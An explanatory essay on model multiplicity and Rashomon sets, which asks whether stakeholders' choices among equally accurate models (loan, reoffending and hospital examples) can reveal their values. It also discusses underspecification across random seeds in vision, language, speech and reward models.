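# Choosing among equally accurate models as a way to elicit human values

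## What the method is and the argument for it

Machine learning can usually produce many models that predict an outcome about equally well but differ in other ways, such as which loan applicants they reject. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Someone therefore has to choose among the models on grounds other than accuracy. One proposal is to show stakeholders a set of equally accurate models, record which they choose, and infer their values from those choices. This is a form of elicitation, which means finding out people's preferences or values by asking them for judgements or choices. Stakeholders are the people a model affects, those who answer for it and those who use it.

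### Models, accuracy and loss

A predictive model is a rule that uses the known facts of a case to guess an unknown one. A lender's model, for example, might use an applicant's income and credit history to guess whether the applicant will repay. To train a model, developers run an algorithm that searches a class of candidate rules for one that closely fits past cases with known outcomes. The class might be all decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) up to a certain depth. The developers then test the model on past cases not used in training.

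Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a model that always predicts "no traffic death in the next year" will be right about almost everyone but worthless for judging risk. A confusion matrix gives more detail, in a table that sorts the test cases by what the model predicted and what actually happened. For a lender, the table has four cells: people who would repay and get the loan, people who would repay and are refused, people who would default and get the loan, and people who would default and are refused.

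Loss is a number that measures how bad a guess is, given the outcome, and training is a search for a model with low average loss. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct guess has a loss of 0, the average loss is the error rate, and the best rule approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. If wrong approvals have a higher loss than wrong refusals, the probability of repayment required for approval rises above one half.

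In an invented example, a lender tests three models on 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay and 500 would default. Each model makes 280 errors, so each is 72% accurate. A model's approval gap is the difference, in percentage points, between its approval rates for two groups of applicants.

| Model | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Approval gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 140 | 10 |
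| B | 100 | 180 | 12 |
| C | 180 | 100 | 3 |

The rest of each confusion matrix follows from these figures. Model B approves 400 of the people who would repay and 180 of those who would default, for a total of 580 loans. Model A makes 500 loans and model C makes 420.

Real loan data can look much like this. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model on a data set from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, and found average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. A decision tree with just seven end points reached about 72%. Despite their similar accuracy, the models relied on different information. Boosted trees (large combinations of small trees) relied most on an external risk score, while logistic regression relied most on how heavily applicants were using their revolving credit.

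A, B and C are tied only if the lender counts both kinds of error equally. If a wrong approval costs twice as much as a wrong refusal, A's errors cost 420 units, B's 460 and C's 380, so the lender should choose C. Advocates of showing people many models argue that users often cannot state such preferences in advance. This is their answer to the objection that the lender should just settle the ratio, put it into the loss and train a single model.

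### The near-optimal set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon Effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to one incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories about it. His simplest case is an equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best. Only one variable appears in more than one of the three examples he printed. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Breiman saw this mainly as a warning to statisticians who infer how nature works from a fitted equation. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that Breiman credited the observation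 to McCullagh and Nelder (1989), and adds that problems without noise may not show the effect to the same extent. Loan default is a noisy problem, since one applicant can default while another with an identical record repays.

The near-optimal set, which much of the literature calls the Rashomon set, makes the idea exact. Fix a class of models and a loss L. A model f belongs to the set if

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

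where "best" is the model with the lowest loss in the class and ε, the tolerance, says how much worse a model may be and still count. If no model in the lender's class makes fewer than 280 errors, then A, B and C all belong even at ε = 0, and a tolerance of 0.01 admits every model with up to 290 errors. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use this form with the error rate on the training data as the loss. They also explain why the tolerance should normally exceed zero: the model that does best on the training data may not do best in use, so a tiny difference in training error is a poor reason for ruling out a competitor.

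Other papers define "equally good" differently. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, set the tolerance at a fraction of the best loss, and their loss penalizes a decision tree's size as well as its errors. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and propose that models should count as interchangeable only if they match on every performance measure the developer cares about. Under that definition, a lender who cared about the number of wrong approvals would no longer put B and C in the same set. So someone has already decided what "equally good" means before any stakeholder sees a model.

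### How the method works

An attribute is a property on which people compare the models, and the table has three: wrong refusals, wrong approvals and the approval gap. A weight is a number for how much a given change in one attribute matters relative to changes in the others, like the factor of two above. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is better on one attribute without being worse on another. If lower figures are better, A, B and C are all on the front among the models tested. A fourth model with 140 errors of each kind and a gap of 11 points would not be, because A makes as many errors of each kind and has a smaller gap.

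The method starts with ordinary training. A developer fixes the data, the class of models, the loss and the tolerance, and finds the lowest loss the class can reach. The developer then collects near-optimal models. For some simple classes, an algorithm can list all or nearly all of them; for other classes, the developer gets a sample by training repeatedly. From these models the developer draws up a short menu of options to show people, and displays each option with its attributes. The lender might show the three rows of the table to a loan officer, a regulator or a panel of applicants. Each person chooses, perhaps once from the whole menu or many times between pairs, and the developer records the choices.

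The developer then looks for weights under which the chosen models score higher than the rejected ones, and takes those weights to be the person's values. Finally, the lender either deploys the chosen model or adds the weights to the loss and retrains, which may produce a model that was not among the options offered.

### The case for choosing from the set

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, start from the usual practice of deploying whichever model scores highest. That makes sense if there is a single most accurate model. If there are several, they argue, developers can pursue fairness, robustness or interpretability without giving up any accuracy. A lender who replaces model A with model C narrows the approval gap from 10 points to 3 and makes no more errors than before. (It does refuse 40 more people who would have repaid, so a change that costs nothing in accuracy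 can still cost something elsewhere.)

Black and colleagues also see an obligation here. Under US credit law, a lender can be liable for a practice that falls harder on a protected group if another practice would meet the same business need with less disparity, and multiplicity means that such an alternative may well exist. And if A refuses an applicant whom the equally accurate B would have approved, accuracy alone no longer justifies the refusal, so the lender owes the applicant a further reason.

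Rudin and colleagues focus on a practical obstacle, which they call the interaction bottleneck. When a user finds a flaw in a model, the developer has to turn the complaint into a constraint and solve a new optimisation problem, and the user may well find another flaw in the resulting model. If the whole set of near-optimal models is available, the user can search it instead. Finding the model with the smallest approval gap takes one pass through the set. Interactive tools allow looser searches. One of them, TimberTrek, displayed 1,365 decision trees for a data set on reoffending. According to Rudin and colleagues, users can find a model that fits what they know "even when that knowledge was not specified in advance".

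Asking the lender to name a cost ratio may not work, because people may have no ratio to name and still recognise a model they are prepared to defend. Heile and colleagues likewise recommend the approach particularly for users who cannot formalise all their goals beforehand. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the point to ethics by having practitioners pick, from the set of equally accurate models, the one that best suits the ethical constraints or the conventions of their field.

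### From selecting a model to specifying values

All of this is advice on how to select a good model. Black and colleagues propose that developers write down and justify their criteria, in what they call a meta-rule, before considering the models that meet it. One of their example meta-rules, for a loan model, requires over 95% accuracy, inputs drawn only from recent banking activity, and near-equal true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model identifies) across demographic groups. Rudin and colleagues let users form their criteria while browsing models, but the result is a model, and they infer nothing further from it.

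Energy planners have a similar practice. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines near-optimal plans from energy-system models with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for choosing between options with several attributes. It ranks the plans by each stakeholder's preferences. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder.

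Eliciting values from model choices works in reverse, by inferring a person's weights from the model they choose. This further step is appealing because a selected model serves only one task, whereas weights could guide retraining when the data change and could supply the reason that the refused applicant is asking for. Equal accuracy also seems to make the choice easier to interpret. Someone who prefers B to a less accurate model may simply want fewer mistakes, but if they prefer B to C and understand that the two make equally many, they must have another reason.

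Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed a similar step earlier, in the AI alignment paper *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They want machine-learning systems to detect when their training data leave the intended goal ambiguous, and then query a human. In a parable they retell, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every photograph of a Soviet tank showed a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank a cloudy one, so the network sorted the pictures by brightness. A better system would consider both tank type and brightness as hypotheses, since both fit the data. It would then ask a person to label an American tank in sunshine, which would rule one of them out. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a similar two-stage training procedure, which needs unlabelled examples from the new setting and a few labels.

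Labeling the tank only partly resembles choosing among loan models, because the person who labels the tank already knows the right answer. Choosing a loan model means deciding whether it is worse to refuse a borrower who would repay or to approve one who would not. That question is harder, and the person may have had no view on it before seeing the models.

Spelled out, the argument for reading the choices as values needs five premises:

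1. The near-optimal set contains the differences people care about.
2. The display shows those differences.
3. The choice expresses a value the person holds.
4. The choices pin down the trade-offs between attributes.
5. The result holds for other situations and for the other people affected.

If all five are true, a developer can train and defend models based on the recorded choices. Selecting a good model requires much less. The set has to contain the relevant differences and the display has to show them, but the choice doesn't have to measure anything.

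There is good evidence, at least for noisy problems, that near-optimal models differ in ways that matter to somebody. In the same reoffending data, Marx and colleagues found that for 44% of people the prediction depended on which model the developer picked from those within 1% of the best. But a large and varied set can still lack the difference a given person wants. If every model within the tolerance has an approval gap of at least 3 points, a stakeholder who wants no gap cannot express that by choosing among them.

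What users learn from a choice also depends on the display. If the loan table lacked its last column, anyone who picked B over C would accept nine extra points of approval gap without knowing it. Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore hundreds of millions of models if the models are well organised. That is an empirical claim about users, and elicitation depends on it more than selection does. A user who overlooks a difference may still get a serviceable model, but a developer who infers the user's weights from that choice will get them wrong.

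A recorded choice may not reflect the chooser's values. A loan officer might pick A because it is first on the list or because the form requires an answer, and the record would look the same as if she had thought hard about it. Suppose instead that she picks B over C because she prefers it. She has accepted 80 more wrong approvals and a wider gap in return for 80 fewer wrong refusals. If she dislikes all three and adds up their weighted amounts, she must give a wrong refusal more weight than a wrong approval, but this choice alone doesn't establish whether she gives it slightly more or ten times more. The problem of identification is whether the recorded choices fit only one set of weights or many.

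Even if the weights were exact, they would be only hers, and they would come from one menu of models and one lender's data. In the energy study, rankings varied so much between stakeholders that no plan was best for all of them. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) examines the promised benefits of near-optimal sets when resources are scarce. It cites work on a related problem, that a near-optimal model which discriminates less in one fixed population may not do so in a new one. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice. For the lender, those people are applicants, and the procedure does not require the lender to ask any of them.

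## Sets of near-optimal models: how they are found and what they leave out

People can only choose among the models a developer has found. Settings fixed before the search determine which differences between models people can choose from, whether the developer lists the whole near-optimal set or only samples it.

### Listing every near-optimal tree

Small decision trees are the best-studied case. They are easy to read, but with ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ of them. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list every near-optimal tree for real data sets. It uses branch and bound, which rules out whole families of trees without examining their members.

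Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants. TreeFARMS scores a tree by adding its errors to a penalty for each leaf (an end point, where the tree approves or refuses), and lower scores are better. If the penalty is one error per leaf and the best tree makes 25 errors with three leaves, it scores 28. A tolerance of 5% then admits any tree that scores up to 29.4.

Some trees split first on whether the applicant rents and then approve every renter. If 28 of the 60 renters in the records defaulted, each of these trees makes at least 28 errors and has at least two leaves, so even one that classified all 40 homeowners correctly would score 30. That is over the limit, so the algorithm can discard all these trees without trying any way of classifying the homeowners. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit would be 30.8 and the algorithm would have to keep searching among them.

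TreeFARMS also uses tighter versions of the test. If two applicants have identical records but only one repaid, every tree misclassifies one of them, so the algorithm can add that error to the minimum score before finishing the tree.

The scoring rule can exclude accurate models. In the example, a tree with 27 errors and two leaves scores 29 and is included, while a tree with 24 errors and six leaves scores 30 and is excluded, even though it makes fewer errors than the "best" tree. The lender may well want short trees, but a stakeholder who would accept a longer tree for fewer errors will never see the six-leaf tree.

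TreeFARMS can run out of memory when there are many features. Heile and colleagues designed PRAXIS to avoid this. TreeFARMS judges an unfinished tree as if the rest might turn out perfect, whereas PRAXIS finishes the tree with a fast rule of thumb and drops a question if the finished tree scores above the limit. On COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds and TreeFARMS took 65 seconds. On a data set with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, a newer exact algorithm called SORTeD took more than 34 hours, and TreeFARMS did not finish. But PRAXIS can lose a good tree if the rule of thumb finishes part of it badly. On 22 data sets for which Heile and colleagues had the complete set of near-optimal trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average.

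Finding the set is close to solved for small trees, but they are a narrow class of models. Most of the PRAXIS experiments allowed at most five questions in a row, and every feature had to be a yes-or-no question. A lender would have to turn income into questions such as "above $40,000?" before the search began, and the trees could then split income only at the chosen thresholds.

### Sampling where a full list is impossible

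There are also methods for two other simple classes of model, generalised additive models and scoring systems. A generalised additive model gives each feature a separate score and adds up the scores. An algorithm can approximate the near-optimal set of these models by sampling from a region around the best coefficients. A scoring system assigns whole-number points to a few features, and the FasterRisk algorithm finds many accurate ones. Rudin and colleagues report that the algorithms for trees, additive models and scoring systems take minutes on most problems of reasonable size.

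Nobody can list all the near-optimal neural networks, so developers train repeatedly, changing the random starting point, the order of the data or the selection of past cases. To see how much such methods miss, Xin and colleagues tried several on decision trees, where they could compare the results with the full list. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS, which produces the full list, found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, one sampling method found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000. Most of the trees from the sampling methods were outside the tolerance.

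A small sample can still be good, because a long list may contain many models that hardly differ. In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng describe a sampler that works with any class of model and any loss, and looks for a few models that weight the features differently. With up to 100 times fewer models than TreeFARMS, it covered a similar or wider range of explanations. But a stakeholder may need models that differ in their decisions, and two models can rely on different features yet refuse the same applicants. A sample built this way might therefore offer little choice in wrong refusals or approval gaps.

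Many developers leave the search to automated machine learning, software that tries many algorithms and settings and normally returns the best model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared the near-optimal sets produced by two such packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. Each package had two hours for each of four splits of the data. The researchers then selected the near-optimal models using seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

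AutoGluon produced larger sets than H2O, but many of its models made similar predictions. Predictions for individual cases varied more among H2O's models at every tolerance. H2O's models also differed more in which features mattered. Neural networks made up 12% of H2O's set at the 1% tolerance and 30% at 15%, while AutoGluon's mix of tree-based models barely changed.

Some of this contrast comes from how the experiment was run. Woźnica and colleagues capped H2O at 20 models because longer runs exhausted the server's memory, and they could not measure feature importance in exactly the same way for every kind of model. Even so, two lenders with the same data and the same tolerance could show their stakeholders quite different sets of models because they used different software, and memory limits could make one of those sets smaller.

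### How large and how varied the sets are

The size of a near-optimal set can be described as a share of the whole model class or as a number of models, and the two can give opposite impressions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the share the Rashomon ratio in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. For decision trees it is usually tiny. Heile and colleagues cite estimates of around 10⁻³⁷% for sets that count as large. The number of models can still be enormous. On COMPAS, Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees with a tolerance of 15% and a leaf penalty equal to half a percentage point of error.

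Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *TIMBERTREK*, used stricter settings on the same data, with a tolerance of 5% and a penalty of one percentage point per leaf. These settings produced the 1,365 trees that their browsing tool displays. The trees vary in shape and features, but all use the defendant's prior offences. Only 33 use neither age nor sex.

A judge might think that prior offences partly record how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, and want a model that ignores them. She can't express that preference by choosing among these 1,365 trees. She can express a preference for leaving out age and sex, but only if the menu includes at least one of the 33 trees that do so. A menu of six trees drawn at random would have about a 14% chance of including one. Wang and colleagues solve this problem with a search panel that filters trees by feature. The filter works well for users who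 already know that they object to age and sex, but helps less if users don't yet know what they object to.

Rudin and colleagues found more variety with the FICO credit data because they compared different kinds of model there. They measured how much each of four models relied on a feature by scrambling that feature's values and recording how much the loss rose.

| Model | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Use of revolving credit |
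|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 1% | 8% | 0% |

An applicant who has just asked several banks for credit might care a good deal whether the lender uses the last of these models or one of the others. But the figures don't show how many applicants would get a different decision, because features often overlap, and a model that ignores one can get the same information from another.

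### The settings and who chooses them

Semenova and colleagues formally define the near-optimal set in terms of the data, the class of models, the loss and the tolerance. If the developer samples from this set, the sampling method also affects which models are found. Each of these factors can remove an option that somebody would have wanted.

The FICO results show the effect of the tolerance. The additive model had the highest average accuracy, 73.8%. If the lender accepts models within one percentage point of that, only logistic regression, at 73.1%, also qualifies. A tolerance of two points adds boosted trees, the neural network and both support vector machines. The random forest, at 69.7%, qualifies only if the tolerance is more than four points. Each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one part of the data to another, so the data give little reason to prefer a tolerance of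 one point to two. But the choice determines whether a stakeholder can pick a model that relies mainly on the external risk score.

The choice of model class also limits which models are offered. A lender who searches only small decision trees will never offer the additive model, however wide the tolerance. This restriction may be sensible, since a loan officer has to explain refusals and a tree with seven leaves is easy to explain. But it also means the lender has judged how much explanations matter before asking anyone.

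The choice of loss can change which tree scores best. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the tree with the best score for accuracy and size has a single leaf and makes the same prediction for everyone. When they replaced accuracy with balanced accuracy, which gives each of the two outcomes equal weight, a tree with six leaves scored best. They also proved that a set built for accuracy contains every near-optimal tree for balanced accuracy if its tolerance is wide enough. A developer who is unsure about the loss can therefore build a set with a wide tolerance and filter it later, though the search takes longer.

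The developer makes most of these decisions, and software makers set some through defaults. Lawyers and regulators may influence the tolerance, but applicants do not. That matters more for elicitation than for ordinary model selection, because the tolerance is itself a trade-off between accuracy and everything else. Someone who would give up three points of accuracy to close an approval gap can't express that preference by choosing from models that are all within two points of the best.

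### Deliberate and arbitrary selection

A set that contains the right model is of little use if that model is never among the options offered to the person choosing. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much disparity between groups a developer can remove by searching a near-optimal set for the fairest model instead of picking one without regard to fairness.

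The widest possible class of models includes every way of assigning yes or no to the people in a data set, so 1,000 people give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models. The most accurate model says yes to everyone whose probability of a positive outcome is above one half. Every other model flips some of its predictions. If a person's probability is p, flipping the prediction adds |2p − 1| expected errors. For an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying, that is 0.1 errors. A lender with 1,000 applicants could therefore flip the predictions for 50 such people and lose only half a percentage point of expected accuracy.

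This makes the fairest model easy to find. To close a gap in approval rates, the algorithm reverses the least certain approvals in the favoured group and the least certain refusals in the other, until the gap closes or further changes would exceed the tolerance. For comparison, Dai and colleagues drew 950 models at random from the same near-optimal set at each tolerance. They also trained 1,000 logistic regression models with varied settings and kept those within the tolerance, which is closer to what a company might do.

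The experiments used three standard data sets: German Credit (1,000 people), Adult (census data on the income of about 46,000), and Heritage Health (about 184,000). Deliberate search removed the whole gap in positive predictions while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and by slightly more than two points on Adult. Random draws reduced the gap much less. On German Credit with a tolerance of two points, taking the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46%. On Heritage Health, random draws from the full set achieved little, though sampling logistic regression models worked better.

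Widening the tolerance does not solve this problem. On German Credit, raising it from 0.5 to 2 points increased the number of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. With large data sets, a model drawn at random from those within the tolerance will almost always be nearly as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, and it is still unlikely to be among the fairest.

The result supports the claim that near-optimal sets can contain differences people care about, including the complete removal of a disparity. But it also means that if a lender hoping to learn people's values draws a menu of models at random, the menu will probably leave out the models that someone with strong views on disparity would choose. The lender can search for those models and add them, but then someone has to name the disparity first, which the method was meant to avoid.

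The fairest models in this study apply a different cut-off to each group, and lawyers disagree about when a company may use a protected characteristic this way. Closing one gap between groups also doesn't settle every question of fairness. On German Credit, the model that equalised positive predictions changed the prediction for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, compared with 6.2% and 5.1% for random models of similar accuracy.

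### Useful allocations that the models miss

*Allocation Multiplicity* tests sets of models that developers can obtain when places are scarce. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 60 ways to make such a selection, all equally useful if usefulness means the number of qualified people selected. Most of these 60 selections may not correspond to any near-optimal model.

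For their case study, Jain and colleagues used data modelled on the records of a large American hospital, which had to choose patients for a programme of extra care. A patient counted as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers ran 250 simulations, each with 1,000 patients, and obtained near-optimal models in four ways. For each model, they gave the places in the programme to the patients with the highest predicted need. The table shows the results when there were 250 places and 32% of patients were qualified.

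| Source of allocations | Models | Distinct allocations | Lowest illness ratio | Same outcome in two allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different feature subsets | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 1.12 | 97% |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 1.19 | 99% |
| Perturbed network weights | 999 | 54 | 1.18 | 99% |
| All equally useful allocations | – | – | 0.86 | 80% |

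The illness ratio compares the number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients with the number among the selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. No sampling method found an allocation with a ratio at or below 1 in this setting. The last column gives the chance that a patient gets the same result from two randomly chosen allocations. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models.

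The number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much choice a stakeholder has. Perturbing the weights of a neural network produced 999 near-optimal models but only 54 different lists of patients, so a stakeholder could compare hundreds of the models without seeing any patient's outcome change.

Part of the explanation is in the data. Among equally sick patients, all the near-optimal models gave lower predictions to Black patients than to White patients, even though race was not a feature. More sampling of the same kind cannot fix an error that every model shares. Someone who wanted equally sick patients to have equal chances could reject every model for this reason, but a record of their final choice would not include that objection.

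However, the comparison with all equally useful allocations is harsher than it looks, because Jain and colleagues judged usefulness in hindsight, when it was known which patients had become ill. No hospital could have picked the allocation with a ratio of 0.86 without knowing this in advance. The gap between 1.12 and 0.86 may therefore reflect models that the sampling methods missed, records with too little information for any model to do better, or both. Jain and colleagues accept that such allocations are hard to find beforehand, but argue that the gap is a reason to collect better information.

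They also tried a remedy that needs only one model, giving three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and distributing the rest by lottery among those just below. In the setting shown in the table, the lottery reached an illness ratio of 1.11 and gave patients the same outcome 94% of the time, barely better than the best sampling methods. It helped more when there were 500 places. The share of selected patients who were qualified never fell by more than about two percentage points. Lotteries seem to spread the places more widely without correcting the bias in the predictions.

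The best reply to both studies is that a developer does not have to accept the limits of one model class. Dai and colleagues point out that a company can search several classes, move the cut-offs or randomise some decisions, and so reach models that ordinary training would not find. This reply is strong when the developer knows what is missing: a lender who wants a smaller approval gap can build a model with one, and the hospital could add features that record illness more fairly.

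Extending the search along particular attributes works less well when the purpose is to discover what people value, because the developer has to guess which attributes to use. It would help to ask people what they dislike about the first menu and let them reject all of it. The developer could then search for what they asked for and show them a second menu. But that brings back some of the back-and-forth between user and developer that the full set was supposed to make unnecessary, and the developer would learn partly from people's stated objections instead of their choices.

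## Underspecification: what test accuracy does not settle

Every figure in the loan table comes from 1,000 test applicants who resemble the people in the training data. Once the lender deploys a model, other kinds of people will apply, and two models with the same figures may make different decisions about them.

### What underspecification means

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a machine-learning pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning test cases from the same source as the training data. The pipeline consists of the data, the class of models, the training method and the test. If the models it can return behave differently on unfamiliar cases, the test gives no reason to prefer one of them, and something arbitrary determines which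 one the developer gets.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and forecasters can estimate only that difference from the case counts. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will have the disease at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. To choose between them, forecasters would need a different kind of data, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious, rather than more early case counts.

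Multiplicity is a property of the models, while underspecification is a property of the pipeline. Models A, B and C show multiplicity on the test data, where their wrong refusals visibly differ. Underspecification causes the most trouble when the models differ only on cases outside the test data.

Underspecification also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on held-out data, so ordinary testing reveals the problem. The models from an underspecified pipeline all do well on held-out data.

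Ordinary distribution shift, in which the cases a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on, can harm every good model in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks helped predict cancer, the most accurate model for those images had to use them, and any well-trained model would do worse on skin without ink. When a pipeline is underspecified, the same shift harms some of the models it produces but not others. A developer has to give up test accuracy to stop a model relying on the ink, but may be able to correct an underspecified behaviour without losing accuracy.

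### Models that differ only in their random seed

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues set out to find how common the problem was. They trained the same model many times, changing almost nothing except the random seed, which determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. They checked that the copies scored alike on held-out data, then ran stress tests to see how they behaved under particular conditions that matter in use.

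| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Scoring how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations: 0.3 to 0.7 |
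| Predicting acute kidney injury | 15 | Score of 34.6 to 36.6 | Lower and more widely spread scores after changes to the timing of records and the choice of blood tests |

In the pronoun task, the wording of each stress-test sentence determines the correct answer, but a model can also rely on how many women work in the occupation mentioned. Copies of one language model, BERT, varied in this reliance about as much as different types of model had in earlier research. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test poorly predicted how strong its reliance was.

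The photograph models also disagreed about individual pictures. Any two gave different answers for about 25% of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and for 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. The pixelation test was an extreme case, since no one would deploy a model that is right only a fifth of the time. On brightened photographs, the models' accuracy varied only about three times as much as on the ordinary test.

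The medical imaging results are more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy within each skin type, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested, and the evidence for the fourth was weak (p = 0.03).

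The kidney models used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained three network designs with five seeds each. They then shifted the records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that play no direct part in diagnosing kidney injury. Both changes affect the record of hospital routine more than the record of the patient's condition. After these changes, two models that differed only in their seed each reversed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

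### Speech, language and reward models

More recent work has found the same pattern in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times, with different random seeds, on the same 460 hours of recordings. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a second collection they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error on the first collection had the highest on the second. Error rates for Black speakers in a third collection differed by up to 4.68 points. After training on 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered much less on most of the fairness measures, though not all.

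Scale also seems to help. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds grow more alike late in training, while smaller ones never do. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, likewise describes language modelling as largely stable, with some exceptions. But models that agree on ordinary text may still differ on unusual requests, and Fehlauer and colleagues found less agreement on rare words than on common ones. Further training can also reintroduce variation. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model trained on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

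Reward models are especially relevant here because developers train them on people's choices. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and the developer trains a language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as people did.

For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and sizes, combining five random seeds for the initial training on general text with five for the training on preferences. At one size, their accuracy on a helpfulness task averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet two reward models with different initial training picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. In a summarising task, two such models disagreed more the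 longer a language model was trained on the scores of one of them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among ten reward models trained on the same data, even though all ten were built on the same language model.

The underlying language model determines some of what the preference data leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. In the paper's own experiments, about 100,000 comparisons were enough to narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama on such words, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from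 both. A developer who uses a reward model to infer the values of the people who made the comparisons may therefore attribute to them values that were already in the language model.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 ranks every pair correctly, but the language model learns very slowly from such small differences. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model can learn far more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an inaccurate one. A better measure can reduce this problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared 13 reward models and found that accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is predicted which one would produce the best language model better than plain accuracy did.

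### Two loan models with the same figures

Suppose the lender's pipeline could return either of two versions of model A. Version 1 approves anyone with at least three years of credit history, and version 2 approves anyone who earns at least $40,000. Of the 1,000 test applicants, 500 meet both conditions and 500 meet neither, so the two versions make the same decision about each applicant, and model A's row in the loan table applies to both.

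The lender then begins to advertise to recent immigrants. It receives 200 applications from people who earn more than $40,000 but have no local credit history. Version 1 refuses them all and version 2 approves them all. If 150 of them would repay, version 1 makes 150 wrong refusals and version 2 makes 50 wrong approvals. Version 1 approves pensioners with long credit histories and low incomes, while version 2 refuses them.

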